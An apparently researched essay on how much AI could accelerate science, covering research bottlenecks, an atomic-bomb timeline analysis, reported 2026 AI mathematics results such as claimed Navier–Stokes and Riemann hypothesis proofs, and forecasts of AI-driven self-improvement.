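Jones took the idea of "marginal returns to intelligence" from Amodei, who uses it to mean how much more a project gains from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. Amodei compares this to an air force that has run out of planes, where extra pilots don't help much. He suggests five things that research could run short of, or that could otherwise slow it down:

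- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly more intelligent forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and habits slow down new technologies, sometimes for good reasons.
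- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some energy.

Amodei thinks most of these limits will loosen over time, except the laws of physics. Biologists might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn only from live animals, and physicists might build a larger accelerator sooner. He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it helps. A trial of a drug with three times the effect generally needs about a ninth as many patients. More effective drugs would shorten trials even if the rules stayed the same, although doctors would still have to wait for any long-term side effects to appear.

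This is also how he arrives at a tenfold speed-up in biology instead of a hundredfold one. He expects researchers could pursue many projects at once, but each project would still need several rounds of experiments. Making a century of progress in ten years would leave time for those rounds, but making it in one year would require almost everything to work the first time, including animal experiments and new laboratory equipment.

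A commenter quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, questions how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these limits. That is a fair objection to treating the tenfold figure as a maximum, but finding each way around a limit, then building or testing it, also takes time. For example, two-week cell studies can't replace two-year animal studies until biologists have shown that the cells give the same results as the animals.

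The effect of more thinking will differ between fields. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the whole research cycle can run on a computer. In other fields, the paper predicts that abundant reasoning will leave scientists with more hypotheses than they can test and more results than they can check. AI research is a mixed case, because researchers can write new code quickly but need computing power to test it. The estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depend heavily on whether researchers need very large experiments.

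### More minds, faster minds and better minds

Having more researchers, faster ones or more able ones helps with different problems.

A chemist with one furnace who is looking for a catalyst would need 100 weeks to test a hundred metals at a week each. Nine extra chemists wouldn't help much unless they brought furnaces. Thinking ten times faster wouldn't help much either, since each test would still take a week. But a better chemist who could rule out eighty of the metals in advance would finish in 20 weeks.

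If a mathematician's proof has twenty steps that each take a month, and each step depends on the one before, extra colleagues may be little help. If she could think ten times faster, she would finish in two months. Extra people help most when the work divides into separate parts, as in the search for treatments for twenty unrelated diseases.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's law to argue that AI agents can speed up routine work, such as screening compounds, but that adding more agents cannot speed up the chain of new insights connecting that work. If routine work makes up about 90% of science, the maximum speed-up is about tenfold, which matches Amodei's forecast. But the 90% is an assumption, and the argument applies only to the number of agents. Agents that think a hundred times faster could also speed up the chain of insights, except where an insight has to wait for an experiment's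 result.

Better minds are harder to include in the research production function. Bloom and colleagues count a researcher who earns twice the usual salary as two researchers. That may be reasonable on average, but two ordinary researchers can't always do what one exceptional researcher can. For example, more reviewers at the National Academy of Sciences might not have found what Frisch and Peierls did.

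### The atomic bomb with unlimited thinking

The atomic bomb illustrates how much these limits matter, though it is only one project and the calculation is very rough. Of the 78 months between the discovery of fission and the test, 31 passed before the British report and 17 more before Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. Building and starting the plants took another 25, and making enough plutonium and finishing the design took the last 5.

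Suppose thinking had taken no time, and only the steps listed in the table had kept their historical pace. Each row adds another step.

| Steps that keep their historical pace | Total months | Greatest speed-up | Date of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and starting the plants | 25 | 3.1 | January 1941 |
| Also making enough plutonium for a bomb | 30 | 2.6 | June 1941 |
| Also government decisions | 47 | 1.7 | November 1942 |
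| Also half of the first 31 months, for money, materials and experiments | 62.5 | 1.2 | Early 1944 |

If only construction time is held fixed, the bomb could have come at most about three times as fast. Even that would have required Roosevelt to approve the factories almost three years before the United States entered the war. The last row is perhaps the most realistic, because the physicists also had to wait for money and graphite, but its figure of one half is a guess.

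A small speed-up could still have changed history. If research had gone 1.7 times as fast, the first atomic bomb test would have taken place two and a half years before Germany surrendered.

Someone who expects more from AI could reply that better thinking would also have shortened construction. With it, the project might have solved the K-25 membrane problem sooner or brought Abelson's thermal diffusion into use before 1944. Better predictions of which kinds of plant would work might also have let Groves concentrate the same workers and materials on one or two of them.

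Suppose such improvements had cut construction from 25 months to 15. With 5 more months to make enough plutonium, the project would have taken 20 months, and the maximum speed-up would have risen from 2.6 to 3.9. The ten-month saving is hypothetical, but it shows why it matters whether AI would be better at planning and engineering or only faster at calculation. In the table, thinking already takes no time, so making it faster would gain nothing.

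Better thinking could also have prevented some failed experiments, but probably not all. Los Alamos gave up its gun-type plutonium bomb only after physicists had measured plutonium from the small reactor at Oak Ridge. A better theorist might have suspected sooner that the design would fail, but would still have had to wait for the reactor to make enough plutonium to test.

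## What has AI contributed to research so far?

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, so if extra thinking speeds up research anywhere, it should do so in mathematics first. During 2026, AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Outside mathematics, the clearest success is an older program that predicts protein shapes, which depended on decades of laboratory work.

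A claimed discovery is more convincing if outsiders chose the problem and checked the answer, and it is worth much less if somebody had already published it. OpenAI overlooked earlier publications in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, one of its vice presidents, announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems online (not the economist who studied research productivity), replied that he calls a problem "open" when he personally doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

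Finding old papers can still save years. A good search might have led Persi Diaconis to the Soviet work on his problem much sooner.

### Problems that outsiders chose

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the group solved them. The rules barred human mathematical help, but experts gave OpenAI's models feedback during the week OpenAI spent on the problems. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the work the models did.

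On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten further results from a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that company staff helped prepare the manuscripts but that the model produced the mathematical arguments. OpenAI also published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A small program called the kernel applies the basic rules of logic and rejects any step that doesn't follow. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

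Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the problem that mathematicians care about, so a person has to read it and decide. The day after the announcement, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed.

OpenAI also chose which results to announce. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, acknowledged that Astra had failed on other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company did not disclose how many. Merton made the same complaint about historical records of discoveries.

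Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a trial that recorded the failures. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom picked the 68 statements that looked most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open on his site. Any solution had to be worthy of a high-level journal if a human had produced it. Five AI models each got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

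According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. This took more than $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Nearly all of that money was spent on failed attempts, since the successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384 each and less than $5,400 altogether.

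Extra attempts helped on two problems, which Astra solved once in three tries each. It solved two others every time and failed in all 172 attempts on the rest. If each of those attempts had an independent 2% chance of success, all of them would fail only about 3% of the time. Running more copies of the same model seems mostly to have repeated its failures.

A better model apparently helped more. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a newer OpenAI model. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI did not have to work within Epoch's budget, and Epoch's test was also harder because it required Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another famous Erdős problem earlier in the year, the written proof was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. The Lean version was so long largely because Lean's standard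 library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published the newer model's solutions as part of a release of 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about how hard it is for computers to find approximate answers.

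Many of the proofs come with Lean versions, but others do not. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Experts had barely started reading the 722 papers, so the small number of withdrawals doesn't show that the rest are correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away as unintelligible.

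OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group has not endorsed them. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because OpenAI has released neither the model nor its prompts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, says people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until they can replicate them. His caution concerns how the model found the proofs, but anyone can check a Lean proof without knowing where it came from.

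### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, included this question among seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the same unreleased model had found such a breakdown in a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth force. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set the model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Brown said. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours,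 which is at most about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the central technique. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge had found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. He alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was public. It also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

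Without OpenAI, the answer might have been delayed by only months. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force, though Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle &amp; fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it. But they had used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so without any AI the delay might have been much longer. As with Parisi's conjecture, removing one team may change much less than removing both.

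Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge checked OpenAI's proof and found that the Lean version does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

### Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory is logically sound and that it has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory is sound, but not that it has a mass gap. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had confirmed that the Lean statement matched the problem, but did not claim to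 fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Balaban's programme had no obvious flaw but was very complicated. He believes "ten Balabans" would have finished the work by the 1990s.

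If Witten is right, this is the best example so far of a discovery that needed only more thinking. The method existed and no experiment was missing, but the proof was delayed about thirty years because too few able people wanted to work on it. It is also a good example of how little such a delay can matter. Witten calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. He thinks a proof of the mass gap would be more useful but is probably far off, because there is no comparable earlier work to build on.

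The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the true count strays from this estimate as little as possible. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, written as 17 million lines of Lean, that he had developed with an internal version of Claude.

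The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, which experts had examined beforehand. Several separate proof checkers then accepted the argument. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident.

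Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me", and says he does not yet fully understand the parts it supplied. Much of the code was unnecessary, and within a week Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version also passed independent checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account of the ideas with help from three AI systems, but it still has gaps.

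Almost everyone already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many published theorems begin by assuming it. Mathematicians wanted to know why it is true, because they hoped to use the ideas elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote after the proof appeared, "Now the work on RH can begin." Mathematicians are already trying to explain the proof, so an explanation will probably come sooner than it did for Mendel's ratios. Until they succeed, the rest of mathematics will gain less from the proof than the headlines suggest.

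Some AI results have already led to others. Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

The last column of the table gives a guess at how long mathematicians would have taken without any AI. Confidence in these figures is low, except in those for the old papers.

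| Result | Who chose the problem | Who checked the answer | How new it was | Plausible wait without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős "solutions", 2025 | Erdős; OpenAI chose which to announce | Bloom | Already published | None |
| Five problems in Epoch's trial | Bloom | Epoch, using Lean | New | Years, possibly decades |
| The 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | Lean for many; people have checked few | Apparently mostly new | Varies widely |
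| Navier–Stokes with a force | Clay Institute | Lean; Hansen's team | New proof using a known technique | 1 to 10 years |
| Yang–Mills theory is sound | Clay Institute | Lean; five physicists | New proof building on Balaban's work | 10 years or more |
| Riemann hypothesis | Clay Institute | Lean; outside mathematicians | New | 10 years or more |

### Laboratory science

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, but AI has had one clear success there. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it entered a contest in which outside organisers gave entrants protein sequences and compared their predictions with shapes that experimenters had found but not yet made public. AlphaFold's predictions were often about as accurate as the experiments. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

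AlphaFold's predictions were new, but it learned to make them from decades of laboratory results in the Protein Data Bank. A similar program could hardly have succeeded in 1980, however well designed, because biologists had not yet done most of those experiments.

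## How large a speed-up do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to speed up much of science and to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Their paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compares AlphaFold's predictions of the shapes of more than 200 million proteins to millions of researcher-years of experiments. Other forecasters are unsure whether AI can keep speeding up even AI research, most of which takes place on computers.

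Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast progress in technology as a whole, while most of the others forecast only how fast AI will improve. Halving the cost of training an AI model would be a large advance in AI research, but it might do little for medicine.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their calculation at the point where AI research effort has caught up with human effort and ask what would happen over the next ten years.

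In their cautious version, the largest training runs have already stopped growing by then because there isn't enough electricity. The computing power for running AI still doubles every year, and its efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year. Over ten years, AI research effort therefore grows about ten million-fold, or fivefold a year. In their optimistic version it keeps growing 25-fold a year, which makes a hundred trillion-fold. (One passage in the paper puts the cautious figure at ten billion, but the growth rates in its own table multiply to ten million.)

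They then put this growth into a research production function that allows for duplicated work and the growing difficulty of discovery. They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the ten years, nearly doubling every year.

A rough calculation shows why the figure is so large. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold in a century, and that century's work has to fit into ten years. If nobody duplicated anyone else's work, effort would have to rise about 850-fold by the end of the decade, which is close to the forecast figure. With a duplication parameter (λ) of 0.5, it would have to rise about 25,000-fold. But a ten-million-fold increase would be enough even if λ were only 0.3, so duplication does not seriously weaken the forecast.

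Experiments are a more serious obstacle to a large speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that laboratory equipment, physical work and slow trials would hold research back, so they raise the required increase from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Even their cautious estimate is a thousand times larger than that.

This allowance assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else, and their argument depends on that assumption more than on any other. In Benjamin Jones's model, it can't. However much thinking AI supplies, research can't speed up tenfold, as a century of progress in a decade would require, unless AI takes over more than half of the research tasks that people now do. The forecast therefore depends less on how fast AI effort grows than on whether AI can take over physical work or find ways to do without it.

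MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons for thinking that it can. One is that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for no progress in particle physics or medicine. This is true of an average, but a century of progress made up mostly of theorems and software would be very different from the last century's progress, which included antibiotics and jet aircraft.

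Their second reason is more convincing. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to choosing the best ones and analysing the results. Laboratories would also have reason to buy more equipment, run more experiments at once and eventually hand the work to robots. The third reason is that AI researchers could master many fields and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. That would make them better thinkers, but it would ease the bottleneck only if it reduced the number of experiments they needed.

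### When AI improves AI

The cautious version of the century-in-a-decade forecast does not depend on AI speeding up its own development. Many faster forecasts do, usually through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software more and more quickly without more computing hardware.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research while the number of computer chips stays fixed. Each improvement in software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds up the next improvement. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

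Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Software has "doubled" when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. In the research production function, *r* is roughly λ divided by β.

Suppose the chips can run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After that doubling, the same chips can run two researchers, and after another they can run four. The table follows Eth and Davidson's example through three doublings.

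| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers and time if r is about 1.7 | Papers and time if r is 1 | Papers and time if r is about 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 6 papers, 3 months |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |

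The number of researchers doubles with each step. If r is above 1, the number of papers needed less than doubles, so each step takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, the number of papers needed more than doubles, so each step takes longer. If r is exactly 1, every step takes the same time.

If r stayed at 1.7, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that an infinite number would fit into eight months. This can't happen, because there is a limit to what any set of chips can do, and r must fall as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson think the limit is probably far above human ability, since there is no evidence that people are close to the most intelligent beings possible.

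Progress could also be fast for a while with r below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, five doublings would take about 300 days and make the software about 30 times better. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to how fast the best AI systems improve today. With r at 3, the same five doublings would take about 73 days. The difference would be much greater in the second year, when progress would have slowed considerably with r at 0.7 and might have reached physical limits with r at 3.

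Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the amount of research has grown. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, except the last, which Eth and Davidson calculated.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
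| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Epoch AI's range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even that figure could be on either side of 1. The estimate for algorithms in general is very rough. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Eth and Davidson divided one by the other, and they advise readers not to rely much on the result. None of these figures is for language models, although Eth and Davidson report that an unpublished analysis by Epoch AI found an r at least as high as for image recognition.

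Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates, which mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main stage of training. They think each could as much as double r, which gives them a best guess of between 1 and 4. But the historical improvements happened while researchers were getting more computing power every year, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

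The adjustments are judgements, and they change r about as much as the choice between chess and image recognition does. The final range includes values above and below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even, which seems about as strong a claim as this evidence can support.

### Would computing power run short?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work, and 10% to the final training of its models. If most past improvements in software depended on growing computing power, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might achieve little more than a thousand would.

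Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find mistakes before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need few experiments, such as better instructions for a model or better programs to support it.

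Cheaper experiments help only if small ones remain useful. Gundlach and colleagues, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Some improvements may therefore be useful only on bigger computers. If researchers stopped getting bigger computers, they might soon run out of improvements that worked on the ones they had.

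But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they were looking for them. AI companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed number. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, and it is hard to rule out from the historical record because the amount of hardware kept growing.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how far researchers and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. If chips become cheaper relative to salaries and companies respond by using far more chips per researcher, one can probably replace the other. If companies keep about the same mix, they probably need both. The estimates depended heavily on how large useful experiments must be, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu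 also helped write, calls the findings inconclusive.

Training time could be another bottleneck. Companies often take months to train their most powerful models, and a new model can't be used until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for instance, they could train the next model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to make it better.

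*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI capabilities can't head towards infinity by a fixed date, as in the eight-month example, unless the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be extremely fast without that. Suppose every round took a month, and successive rounds multiplied AI's capabilities by two, four, eight and so on. After five months they would be about 33,000 times as great, but there would be no date at which they became infinite.

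### Is AI already speeding itself up?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI, which still works alongside people, already improves itself enough to keep progress accelerating. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without additional human researchers, chips or other outside help.

In their model, this happens when three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

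return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The return to research is essentially r. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because they estimate that algorithms have been improving about threefold a year while research effort has grown at about the same rate.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the last number in the formula 6.5. To stop progress from slowing when r is 1, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, so each point has to increase it by about 15%.

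Nobody knows how much a point adds, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain overall.

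Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, though AI's effect on its own progress is getting stronger. One reason they give is that the engineers probably overestimated their productivity gains. Another is that total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research also needs computing power.

However, 9% is the average effect over the whole period, and what matters is the current effect. If the effect rose steadily from zero, an average of 9% would put it at about 18% now, which is above the threshold. If productivity actually only doubled, the average would be about 4% and the current effect about 9%. Because the answer depends so much on how far the engineers exaggerated, it's hard to be confident that the current effect is above or below the threshold.

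The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of development, that algorithms are improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and even the average of 9% exceeds it. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

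Two of the paper's authors call these estimates "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which is a weaker claim than expecting one.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar test, a "reproduction number" that shows whether each improvement leads to larger or smaller ones in later generations of AI. This number is much like the number of new fissions each fission causes in a nuclear chain reaction. In the simplest version of the model, making research more productive speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore does not by itself show that AI has started to sustain its own acceleration, just as a strong neutron source can cause many fissions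 in a lump of uranium too small to explode.

### How wide is the range?

One of the fastest forecasts, an older one from Situational Awareness, was that automated researchers would improve AI's effective computing power at least 100,000-fold in a year. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Algorithms had been improving about threefold a year, so this would be ten years of progress in one.

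Participants in an August 2025 METR survey were much more cautious. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 8%. These forecasts are more than a year old, and AI has since become much more useful to its developers, so the same people might give higher figures today.

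Forecasters can also agree that AI will automate AI research but disagree about how much faster the research will go. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Someone could agree with him and still expect progress to slow down soon afterwards because they think r is below 1.

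Even a long acceleration in AI software might not spread to the rest of science. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Developers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise on such problems and improve. Checking whether a medical research programme was a good idea is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, with rapid progress in mathematics and software and slow progress in messier subjects.

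In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce AI that is superhuman at everything. He points out that AI companies have increasingly focused on coding and AI research rather than general intelligence. If he is right, AI could become extraordinarily good at improving its own test results without bringing MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress much closer. But an AI system that was very good at designing algorithms might find one that let AI learn unfamiliar work from a few examples, which would broaden its abilities.

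AI could even stop accelerating within its own narrow field. If training a model has two equally costly stages and AI can improve only one of them, then by Amdahl's law it can at most halve the total cost. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", so a few months of acceleration would not show that it would last.

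The money AI earns could also speed up progress. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled office worker. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for more chips that would earn more money in turn. Buying more chips would relieve a shortage of computing power, but much more slowly than better software could, because people would have to build chip factories and power stations. Construction would account for a large part of the delay, as it did with the atomic bomb.

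There is little sign so far of such an effect across the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But individual AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year and already helps pay for more chips. Politics could slow this down. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

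### What could measurements settle?

Several of these disagreements are about facts that AI companies could measure and, in some cases, probably already know. Most of the suggestions in the table come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Question | Evidence so far | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are algorithms improving? | Estimates from threefold to tenfold a year | Companies publishing how much computing power they used to train models since 2024 |
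| How much does a more capable AI speed up research? | Mostly researchers' own estimates | Trials that give researchers newer or older models at random |
| Can researchers replace computing power? | Inconclusive estimates from prices | Trials that give teams different numbers of researchers and chips at random |
| How much of the research budget goes on running AI researchers? | Almost nothing public | Companies publishing how they divide their spending |

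Experiments with whole teams would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI researchers in place of people. They also suggest an even cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers would achieve almost as much as doubling both, computing power is probably not a serious bottleneck. Managers might be wrong, but they decide how to spend the money and have good reason to think about it carefully.

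Measurements made today can show what r is now, but not what it will be once AI does all the research or how soon software will approach its limits. Measurements of algorithms also can't predict whether people will decide to slow AI research down, as several leading AI developers did for short periods in 2026.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast also depends on facts about laboratories outside the AI industry. Biologists could record how much time they spend on each project thinking, how much they spend waiting for cells to grow or equipment to become free, and how many of their experiments better planning would have avoided. The number of avoidable experiments would be the hardest to judge, but it matters most to whether extra thinking can make up for slow experiments.

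## Would faster research bring dangers like those of nuclear weapons?

Faster research might produce more technologies as destructive as the atomic bomb, and it might leave people less time to bring each one under control. Either could happen without the other. If a century of progress took only a decade, governments would have less time to respond to each new weapon, even if none was more destructive than an improved rifle. Research at the ordinary pace might still produce a terrible weapon over a century, but leave governments decades to agree on rules for it.

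### Drawing from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

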